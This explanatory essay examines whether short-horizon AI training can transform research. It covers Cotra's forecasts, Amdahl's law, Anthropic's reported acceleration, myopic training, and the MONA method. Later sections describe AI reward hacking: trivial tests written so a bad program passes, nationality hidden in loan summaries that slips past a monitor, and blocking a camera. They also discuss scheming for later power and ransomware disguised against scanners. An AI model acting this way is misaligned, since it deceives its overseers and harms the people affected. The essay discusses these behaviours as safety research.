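Some skills, such as judging which research problems deserve years of work, may not carry over from short tasks to long ones. AI could still have an enormous effect if it did nearly everything else and people supplied the missing judgment. The size of the effect would depend mainly on how much work people still had to do. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, where AI now writes most of the code and the models improve about twice as fast as before. That is a large gain, but far less than the tenfold acceleration Cotra called transformative.

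### Work that comes in short pieces

In 2020 Cotra thought models trained on short-horizon problems, with methods much like those already in use, could automate or greatly speed up more than 5 percent of economically valuable labour. She expected this to be true whether one measured labour by hours, wages or value added. Her examples included:

- customer service and telemarketing, such as taking orders at a drive-through restaurant
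- personal assistance, such as scheduling, routine emails and booking medical appointments
- research assistance, such as finding citations, summarising papers and looking for errors in code
- repetitive factory work that needs nimble hands, such as tying knots, gluing and folding.

All of this work divides into short, fairly repetitive pieces. Engineers can collect examples of each piece or build an environment where a model can practise it. Older robots could not do factory work of this kind because every knot or fold is slightly different, so no single programmed movement works every time. A network could learn to handle the variation, partly in simulation.

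For customer service, Cotra imagined training a model first on internet text, then on transcripts of real calls. The model would then start taking calls with a person ready to step in, and further training would use ratings from customers or supervisors as rewards. None of these stages needs a horizon longer than a call. She claimed only that engineers could design a suitable training problem and that a large enough model would learn the job from a normal amount of data, not that such projects would be affordable or practical in 2020.

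Automating 5 percent of labour would not be transformative by itself. If that work became free and the people who did it moved to equally productive jobs, output would rise once, by about 5 percent (a factor of 1/0.95). An economy that doubles every 25 years grows that much in about two years.

### From short tasks to faster research

Short-horizon models could have a much larger effect by speeding up research. Cotra described two ways a single model could make the economy grow ten times faster. It could take over a wide range of jobs, so that much of the economy ran at the speed of computers. Or it could speed up research much more than tenfold and produce another transformative technology within a couple of years, such as atomically precise manufacturing or a more powerful AI.

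A model might help transform science without being a complete scientist, because developers can run many copies of it at once. A researcher could choose the question and divide up the work, and the copies could write code, run experiments and check results. Anthropic already works somewhat like this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

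Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that longer projects tend to be easier to divide among people. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to share, because each action depends on what came before. A day's work is a little easier to divide, and a month's easier still. Projects that take years of labour nearly always consist of smaller pieces that different people can do at the same time. She suspects that many large software projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks, just as an arithmetic test with a hundred questions is a hundred very short tasks.

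If so, agents that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on a project of any size. Some would plan and assign the work, others would do it, and all would keep records so that no single agent had to understand the whole project. Agents are cheap and patient enough to write far more documentation than human teams do.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, describes a case that fits this picture. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. That is a little over one working day per fix, so the project was long mainly because it contained so many short tasks.

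Cotra doubts that every project will divide so neatly. People do better work when they understand the wider aim, and a list of separate tasks doesn't fully convey it. She suggests that dividing a six-month project clearly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. In that case, the project would finish only three times faster even if all the other work took no time, and the planning would be too long a task for an 80-hour agent. Some tasks may not divide at all, such as a mathematician's year of struggling with a conjecture before a breakthrough.

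### Is long-range planning where AI would help most?

Barak and Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that most of AI's power would come from short-term systems. They call a goal short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as they can with software, a scientific paper or a bridge design. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Nobody can confidently judge a ten-year company strategy until the company has carried it out. This distinction concerns a system's goals, but it overlaps with effective horizon length because both depend on how soon someone can tell good work from bad.

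Barak and Edelman mainly argue that extra intelligence brings diminishing returns when planning far ahead. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a complex simulation is much more accurate than a simple rule for the next few days. Its advantage shrinks as the forecast reaches further ahead, until it does no better than the simple rule. They expect the futures of companies and countries to be similarly unpredictable, because they depend on many people who are hard to predict. An AI engineer could therefore be far better than a human engineer, while an AI chief executive would have little advantage over a human one with AI advisers.

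They support this with the scores of Swedish men on a military entrance test. The scores are in standard deviations above the average.

| Occupation | Cognitive score | Yearly earnings, thousand kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Medical doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
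| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Barak and Edelman argue that quick information processing is not the key to leadership. If it were, they say, companies would choose their leaders from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about three standard deviations above the average. Doctors score higher than the heads of large companies, who earn three times as much.

This is weak evidence about AI. The table compares occupations, so it doesn't show how much ability helps within one. Heads of larger companies score higher and earn more than heads of smaller ones. The differences between people may also be tiny compared with the difference between people and a future AI. The forecasting argument is more persuasive, since no amount of intelligence can recover information that isn't there. But nobody knows how far ahead a business can forecast before it reaches that limit.

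One reader objected to treating science as short-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had an outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about three-dimensional shapes, but its usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The research programme behind a paper may be hard to judge even when the paper itself is easy to judge.

Also, diminishing returns would limit only the quality of an AI's plans. An AI chief executive whose judgment is no better than a person's might still make decisions much faster. If companies leave strategy to people because an AI wouldn't be any wiser, waiting for those people's decisions could slow down everything else.

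### Abilities that evolution tuned

Cotra expected long horizons mainly because she thought a model able to transform the economy on its own would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. A substitute for any human worker would have to learn on the job. An automated scientist would have to absorb new ideas with little help, because human colleagues couldn't keep up. In both cases, some of what the model had to learn would be missing from its training data.

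Neural networks learn more slowly than people. OpenAI's Dota system trained on 7,000 years' worth of play, while professional players of such games train for a few years. Cotra thought people might learn faster because they can reason about what a piece of information implies, whereas the standard training algorithm applies the same kind of update to every example. That algorithm had not become dramatically more efficient in decades, so she doubted that researchers would soon design one by hand that could match people. She thought they would more likely use meta-learning, in which ordinary training produces a network that learns in its own, better way.

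Evolution seems to have done something similar. Many animals can learn things their ancestors never encountered, and dogs can learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. Cotra thought evolution had probably shaped the brain's structure, its motivation and attention, and its development in childhood to make learning more effective. The relevant generations probably lasted months or years on average, so her first guess was that telling which of two similar models was the better learner might take about as long. This guess is about the length of each training sample, so it doesn't imply that training would need as much computation as evolution did.

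The comparison with evolution may overstate the horizon needed. Engineers can test learning directly, whereas evolution could select for it only through its effects on survival and reproduction. They can give a model an unfamiliar game and score it after an hour, as in Cotra's example of a video-game learner. The horizon is then the time it takes to learn one new skill, which for many jobs is hours or days. Years-long horizons would be needed only for abilities whose value takes years to appear, perhaps including mastery of a scientific field. Cotra also pointed out that people can plan for outcomes more than a generation away, so abilities that evolved over one period can work over a longer one.

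Barak and Edelman question how much an AI would need to learn on the job. They estimate that a worker reads or hears about 2 million tokens a year. At that rate, a trillion tokens of training data equals about 500,000 years of experience (they give 5 million, apparently an arithmetic slip). They expect training to determine many of a system's basic abilities and later experience to add comparatively little. That is plausible for established professions, but it doesn't answer Cotra's concern about research, where a model has to master ideas that nobody had thought of when its training ended.

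Her argument is also about a model that works alone. If people help, the model doesn't need every ability, but then its effect depends on how quickly those people work.

### The part that doesn't get faster

Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 days unchanged. The project now takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster. If people also spend one day checking for every ten days of work the AI replaces, that adds 8 days, and the project takes 36 days, which is about 2.8 times faster than before.

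Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

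If long-horizon work takes up a fifth of research time and AI can't speed it up, research can't become more than five times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. To make research more than ten times faster, AI would have to speed up more than 90 percent of it.

The table also suggests how a modest acceleration could suddenly become a large one. Raising the share from 50 to 60 percent lifts the limit from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 90 to 99 percent lifts the limit from 10 to 100. If each generation of AI helps people build one that can do slightly more of the research, most of the speed-up would come as the share approached 100 percent.

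The formula assumes that a project needs the same mix of work as before. But researchers can change the mix when AI makes part of it much faster. Instead of thinking for a month about which three experiments to run, they might run a hundred. They can also divide the remaining work differently. A laboratory whose ten researchers used to spend 80 percent of their time on tasks that AI now does could have all ten spend their full time on the rest. It could then run up to five times as many projects, even if each one took as long as before.

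Some delays are harder to avoid. Anthropic points out that greater intelligence doesn't make it possible to learn what a drug does over decades of use, or to hold an election sooner than a constitution allows. These delays would limit an AI trained over long horizons just as much as one trained over short horizons.

### Research inside Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on how AI affects research, though it collected most of them itself. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its main codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

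In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had judged an earlier staff survey, in the company's February risk report, to be weak evidence because of its small sample, broad questions and framing. Past METR research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. Short-horizon systems would most likely have their effect in this way.

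According to Anthropic's own index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint explains that "led" means the AI could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. AI either led or collaborated closely with people on more than 90 percent of the work, but it did none of the work fully autonomously.

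Anthropic's experiments suggest that Claude does best when it can measure its own progress quickly. In one test, a model has to make a small training program run as fast as possible, and it can change the code, time it and try again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. These numbers depend on how inefficient the original program was, so Anthropic warns against reading them as the speed-up for real training.

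In another experiment, a team of Claude agents worked on the open problem of how well a weak AI model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Each method's score was the percentage it closed of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computation. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so success on the quickly measured problem only partly solved the problem people cared about.

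Choosing a direction is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 research sessions in which a person had pursued an unproductive idea. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared Claude's suggestion with the person's choice. It rated suggestions from the best model of November 2025 as better 51 percent of the time, and those from the best model of April 2026 as better 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other sessions, where the person's next step had been a good one, it rated Claude's as better only about 20 percent of the time. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that Claude could choose a research programme, because the test covers only the next step in a session.

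### Where the work now waits

As Claude wrote more code, human review became a bottleneck at Anthropic. The same happened in computer security outside the company. In the first weeks of an Anthropic project called Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities. Fixing vulnerabilities, rather than finding them, then limited how quickly defenders could make software safer.

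Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs* describes an Anthropic study that found agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person. A session would finish only 1.25 times faster if the agents did their own share instantly, but five times faster if people never kept them waiting. The waiting may slow work less than this suggests, since one person can supervise several agents at once. But the share of sessions spent on supervision, meaning setting up, directing and checking AI systems, rose from 10 percent in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026.

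Anthropic has reported an overall speed-up well below the growth in code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's later study of Anthropic had a similar result, finding that the pace of progress had roughly doubled by October. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR's estimate from the company's own benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's estimate describes the speed of research, while METR's describes how fast the resulting models improve.

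In informal polls, some employees said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Bottlenecks could explain much of the gap between these claims and METR's estimate. Much of AI research consists of waiting for computers to run experiments. If half the work went 12 times faster and the other half didn't change, the whole would go 1.8 times faster. Employees may also overestimate how much AI helps them.

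METR worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed staff and saw results from unreleased models. It found that researchers used AI mainly as an assistant and that progress did not yet depend on fully autonomous work. According to Diario Popular, METR warned that the benchmark index covers easily checked tasks and might exaggerate the improvement. The earlier period might also have been unusually slow, making the recent pace look more impressive. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, had removed evidence.

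### Science and work outside AI companies

Anthropic also studied how scientists use Claude, looking at 207,000 research sessions from August and September 2026, according to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

| Activity | Share of researchers' working time | Share of Claude research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | 28.6% | 11.5% |
| Analysing data | 27.6% | 33.7% |
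| Writing and communication | 16% | 32% |
| Developing ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% |

Scientists use Claude most for analysis and writing, which together take up about 44 percent of their time. If AI made both ten times faster and changed nothing else, research would go about 1.6 times faster. If both took no time, research would go 1.8 times faster.

By the same calculation, if people only came up with ideas and hypotheses and everything else took no time, research could go 14 times faster. So in most sciences, slow data collection currently limits research more than the kind of judgment that might need long-horizon training. A longer training horizon wouldn't shorten the time cells take to grow, for example. However, the 7 percent understates the importance of good ideas, because a poor choice of problem can waste all the work that follows.

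AI research is an exception, since most of its experiments run on computers. Researchers in AI and machine learning make up 1.2 percent of the world's researchers but account for 15.2 percent of the research sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This fits Cotra's later view that AI would transform its own field first, but it doesn't show that the gains will spread quickly to chemistry or medicine.

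In the wider economy, productivity gains from AI have been largest in the kind of work Cotra expected, but are still modest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites gains of 14 to 15 percent in customer support, 26 percent in software development and 50 percent in marketing output. It finds that AI helps most with structured work whose results are easy to monitor. A third of the organisations surveyed expected AI to reduce their workforce within a year, but overall employment figures did not yet show large job losses.

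Customer support has one of the shortest horizons on Cotra's list, but a 15 percent gain is far from automation. A short horizon may reduce the compute needed to train AI for a job, but companies still have to connect the AI to their records, decide when a person should take over, and accept responsibility for its mistakes. Such figures also measure how much AI has helped workers so far, and it may be capable of more.

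Anthropic's Economic Index for January 2026 reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Even so, Claude could do large parts of some jobs, including those of data entry workers and database architects. A job may last for years but consist mostly of tasks that an AI can finish and someone can check on the same day.

### Why these systems are not a clean test

Companies also trained the AI systems of 2026 with reinforcement learning on longer episodes, so these systems are not a clean test of short-horizon training alone. At a human reading speed, an episode of a million tokens lasts two or three subjective days. If such an episode were scored only at the end, that part of the training would fall in Cotra's medium-horizon case, even though next-word prediction kept the average horizon for the whole training run much shorter.

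The doubling of progress at Anthropic is evidence that AI can noticeably speed up research without training episodes that last for subjective years, since even a million-token episode is hundreds of times shorter than that. It doesn't prove that short-horizon training would have been enough.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Claude's weaker judgment about what to investigate might come from a lack of long-horizon training, too little data on how researchers make such choices, or a model that is still too small. Researchers could separate these explanations by training two models identically, except that one is limited to episodes of a few minutes, and comparing how much each speeds up the same research team.

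## What is lost when an AI is deliberately kept short-sighted?

Some safety researchers would keep training short-sighted even if developers could train on long episodes. If a system's reward depends on results a year away, it may earn more by hiding its mistakes, gathering resources or influencing the people who will grade it. If the reward depends only on the present action, those preparations earn nothing. The system may also never learn useful strategies that take a long time to work. In small experiments, a short-sighted training method from Google DeepMind prevented cheating and improved the work the researchers wanted. But nobody has measured how much it would reduce performance on work that depends heavily on long-range strategy.

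### Training, computation and goals

An AI can be short-sighted in its training, its computation or its goals, and it can be short-sighted in one of these ways but not the others. Training is myopic if its scores ignore later results, computation is myopic if the system doesn't work out what may happen later, and goals are myopic if the system doesn't steer towards outcomes beyond the present task. For example, developers might train a network to predict a chess master's next move and score each prediction as soon as it is made. To predict well, the network may have to work out the opponent's replies several moves ahead. If so, its computation isn't myopic even though its training is, and it still needn't have any goal of winning.

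Language models show the same split. Training scores each next-token prediction immediately, but the network can reuse its intermediate calculations when it predicts later tokens. Training therefore adjusts the calculations at each token partly to reduce errors on later ones.

To measure the effect of short-sightedness, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, made some networks myopic by stopping later errors from changing earlier calculations during training. In an artificial task, a small network received a series of random numbers. Usually it only had to repeat the latest number x, but with probability p it had to add up sin(10x) for the previous ten. Calculating ten sines at once is hard for such a network, so it helps to calculate each one when its number arrives. With p at 0.3, the ordinary network had a scaled error of 0.003, while the myopic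 network's error was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary network prepared in advance even with p at 0.01, when each sine had a 90 percent chance of never being needed.

The difference was much smaller in language models the size of GPT-2, where the calculations that helped predict the next word mostly also helped predict later words. It became noticeable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters.

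Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning inside models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Models that planned successfully internally represented a coming word, such as "accountant", which made them write "an" instead of "a" before it. Larger models were better at this. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often settled on a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that, as models get larger, information they could use for planning appears at line breaks, although its strength varied considerably among the three model families.

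So a model trained myopically can still look ahead, which makes it more useful. It also means that developers can't rule out planning just because they scored every word separately. But preparing a rhyme is very different from pursuing a goal for next year. Ordinary text prediction doesn't reward a model for steering the text towards easier words, because the document already exists. Reinforcement learning does, because what the model writes early in an episode affects its later reward.

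### Long episodes and long-term goals

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, is about whether AI systems might behave well during training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith examines how training could produce long-term goals, and distinguishes training on long episodes from using short episodes to produce a system with long-term aims.

If an episode lasts a month, training penalises a system that ignores what its actions will cause three weeks later. A system that wants reward within the episode would have a reason to help seize control of the reward process, if that could increase its reward within the month. But nothing in the training directly encourages it to care about the following year. Training would penalise it for giving up reward this month for a better result next year, just as it would with five-minute episodes.

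Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. Longer episodes give a system more practice at reasoning about distant consequences, and that habit could later serve a longer-term goal. He also suspects that a system trained to care about a month is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about five minutes, but he admits he can't justify this intuition.

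Suppose a company wants a system that maximises next year's profit. It can't wait a year for the result of each attempt, so managers score the system's actions today by how much they seem likely to raise that profit. The episodes are short, and no reward depends on what actually happens next year, but training might still give the system the goal of maximising next year's profit.

Training on the managers' scores might also produce a system that only tries to impress the managers. If they are very good at predicting profit and hard to fool, pursuing profit will please them as well as anything else would. But they may approve a plan that makes the company successful in three years without noticing that it also seriously harms other people. A reward based on the actual results could reflect that harm, while the managers' scores can't distinguish a system whose goal is profit from one whose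 goal is profit without the harm. Carlsmith thinks this makes it easier to instil a dangerous long-term goal by accident. Training with a short effective horizon therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will have short-term goals.

### Scoring each action when it happens

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, proposes a way to get useful long-range behaviour without rewarding long-range results. The method aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want and that work only in combination.

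After each action, an overseer (a person, or a model acting for one) gives a score for the immediate result and for how useful the action seems for the rest of the task. The overseer must not wait to see what the action leads to. Training then uses this score to adjust that action alone, and the process starts again with the next one. If r(t) is the immediate reward at step t and a(t) is the overseer's approval, the credit for an action under the two methods is

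ordinary reinforcement learning: r(t) + r(t+1) + r(t+2) + …

MONA: r(t) + a(t).

In one of the team's experiments, a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer checks that the tests are correct but not that they cover the whole problem. With invented scores, the incentives could look like this:

| | Score for the tests | Score for the program | Credit for the tests, ordinary | Credit for the tests, MONA |
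|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Trivial tests | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.09 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make the next step easier. MONA gives the model no reason to prefer them, even though the overseer can't tell them from non-trivial ones. Process rewards alone don't remove the incentive, because ordinary training still adds them up over later steps.

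MONA's approval is much like the managers' scores in Carlsmith's example. But Farquhar and colleagues want a system that does what seems good to the overseer at each step, while Carlsmith's managers want one that cares about the distant result. The same scores could produce either kind of system. Farquhar's team acknowledges that MONA only removes an incentive, and that a system could still pursue long-term goals it acquired in some other way.

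### What happened in the experiments

The team compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same supervision in the two that used language models.

| Environment | How a system could cheat | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then a program | Write tests that any bad program passes | High measured score, poor programs | Lower measured score, better programs |
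| Summarising a loan application, then deciding | Hide the applicant's nationality in the summary | Used nationality | Did not use nationality |
| Pushing a box into a hole under a camera | Block the camera and push in a second box | Blocked the camera | Pushed in one box |

In the programming task, the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash to act as a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary system was cheating openly. When asked for a program that sorts numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, each using an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA system wrote a program that sorted the list. It kept improving throughout training and did better than the ordinary system on tests that neither had seen. A penalty for long programs probably made the cheating more extreme.

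The researchers deliberately biased the loan data so that an applicant's finances predicted the "correct" decision 70 percent of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA system roughly reached this limit. The ordinary system exceeded it by describing similar finances more favourably for one nationality than for the other. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. But when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary system's score fell sharply and the MONA system's didn't.

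In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the system still hid the information. They think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which made a hidden signal easier to learn. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce concealment, but not that the monitor caused it.

The camera task took place on a four-by-four grid and allowed longer sequences of actions, and the researchers could vary how many future steps training counted. Counting more steps made cheating more likely, but when approval was noisy, the system needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without cheating. If blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, training could safely use a longer horizon. MONA also eliminated cheating in a system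 that initially cheated every time.

These results are encouraging, but the researchers built the environments to make cheating likely, and both language-model tasks had only two steps. They also tried an auction game in which two systems could have colluded to keep prices low. Neither kind of training produced stable collusion, so that experiment couldn't show whether MONA can prevent collusion.

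In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) returned to the camera task and used the original team's released data to confirm that ordinary training ended with 91.5 percent cheating and 7.7 percent intended behaviour, compared with 0 and 99.9 percent for MONA. He did not repeat those training runs in full. In his new experiments, he replaced the ideal approval scores, which the original team had calculated from a known good strategy, with the predictions of simple trained models. This is closer to real use, where nobody has a perfect overseer.

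The best of these systems never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. This is weak evidence of how much performance is lost when approval is imperfect, because Heath trained the system for 1,536 steps, while the original runs lasted about a million. He points out that a system that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Most of his results also come from a single run.

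### How much foresight can approval supply?

In theory, MONA need not lose any performance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval equals the future reward the best possible strategy would earn, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If approval instead equals the future reward an expert would earn, MONA does at least as well as the expert. At each step it chooses the action that would be best if the expert then took over. Suppose the expert's usual move would lead to an expected reward of 70 and another move would lead to 75. MONA takes the second, whereas perfect imitation would copy the first. Many such small improvements could add up to performance well above the expert's.

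These proofs assume that the overseer can estimate future reward accurately, but some good strategies will look bad to any human overseer. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go system, played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that baffled top players and later turned out to be brilliant. A system trained with MONA would probably never have learned this move, because an expert would have scored it as a mistake.

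Checking what happens next could improve the overseer's foresight. Farquhar's team tried this in the loan task. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen copy of the model made the loan decision, and the result determined the summary's approval. The cheating came back because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the frozen copy. A prediction market could fail in a similar way. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward, and push up the approval without anyone telling the overseer why.

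Overseers can get help understanding a plan without reintroducing this problem, as long as they base their approval on whether the plan makes sense to them. But the more closely approval tracks actual results, the more MONA behaves like ordinary training. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating that takes a single action, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers, so developers have to keep each action small enough to judge.

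### A long forecast made of short ones

Forecasting is a promising use for short-sighted systems, because forecasters don't have to act on the world. *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post by Arun on Redwood Research's blog, considers a model that only cares about reward it will receive soon after answering. During training, its one-month forecasts could be checked against what happened, but a reward model had to grade the longer ones immediately. The model may then answer honestly about next month but give answers about next year that merely sound good, even if it could do better.

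Arun's solution is to have the model predict what its own next forecast will be. Suppose the question is whether a candidate will win an election on 7 November. The answers below are invented.

| Date | What the model has to predict | Answer | What happens a month later | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Its September answer | 60% | It answers 55% | 0.0025 |
| 7 September | Its October answer | 55% | It answers 70% | 0.0225 |
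| 7 October | The election result | 70% | The candidate wins (100%) | 0.09 |

Each answer gets a score within about a month, although people can use the August forecast immediately. In October, the model does best by giving its true estimate of the candidate's chances. Suppose that in September it assigns equal probability to an October estimate of 70 percent and one of 40 percent. Answering 55 percent gives an expected squared error of 0.0225, while answering 70 gives 0.045. The average is therefore the best answer, and it is also the model's September estimate of the candidate's chance of winning. The same reasoning applies in August, so the model does best by giving its true estimate then too.

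The calculation is nearly the same as temporal-difference learning, but Arun mainly wants to give a capable model a reason to use the ability it already has. The method might therefore work before any further training, though the model would have to believe that developers will carry out the later steps and reward it as promised.

The chain also needs a trustworthy result at the end. Without one, the model could be rewarded for any answer, as long as it correctly predicted that it would give the same answer next month. The method is therefore a poor way to ask whether AI systems will take control from people, because systems that did so might also control the rewards. A flawed measurement causes a similar problem. If developers ask which safety test works best and score the answer on artificial examples, the model could be rewarded for recommending a test that works only on those examples.

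As in temporal-difference learning, small biases can add up along the chain. If the true chance stays at 60 percent and the model adds three points to every answer, its forecasts will be 63 percent in October, 66 in September and 69 in August. Training can correct this, because each forecast is three points higher than the next. Publishing a forecast may also make it come true. Arun imagines AI companies asking whether their competitors will stay cautious. The model predicts a race, so each company speeds up, and the model receives full reward for its forecast.

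Training another system to produce favourable forecasts would make these problems worse, because it would reward that system for exploiting any weakness in the measurement. The proposal is therefore better suited to advising people than to training an AI manager. Arun argues for it but gives no experimental results.

### Would competition favour longer horizons?

A company that trains on real results can find strategies that no overseer would have approved. If those strategies earn more money or win more battles, competitors that rely on human foresight may fall behind or abandon their caution. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA will, almost by definition, get less measured reward than ordinary training. In 2025 they didn't recommend it for existing systems, whose cheating they thought developers could still detect and correct.

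But measured reward can be a bad guide to what a company wants. In the programming task, the system with the higher score wrote worse programs, and customers would soon have noticed. Human foresight can also supply much of the missing signal, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. The noisy scores in the camera task were often good enough. And if Barak and Edelman are right that extra intelligence brings little advantage in long-range planning, giving up unusual long-term strategies would be a small loss.

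The competitive advantage also depends on how quickly results arrive. A company can't run many year-long episodes before its rivals release their next models, so for slow work everyone has to rely largely on judgment. Companies face more pressure to train on outcomes in advertising, trading and computer security, where results arrive within hours or days and computers can measure them. Adopting MONA in these fields may put a company at a significant disadvantage, even though the tasks don't need years of foresight.

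Competition is a poor safeguard when the harm falls on someone else. Farquhar's team imagines an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. If developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner detects the malicious code, ordinary training may teach it to disguise the code. As an invented example, suppose a strategy nobody understands has a 90 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 10 percent chance of losing 200. Its expected value is 9 − 20 = −11. If the company bears only a tenth of the loss, the expected value to the company is 9 − 2 = +7. Companies that use the strategy will then tend to do better than those that don't, although everyone together is worse off.

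Companies can also train between full myopia and the full length of the task, letting training count a few more steps at a time and relying on approval for the rest. Each extension may improve performance. In the camera task, the researchers knew how many steps it took to cheat and could stop short of that number. A company training a system to run part of its business wouldn't know the number, and might find out only after passing it.
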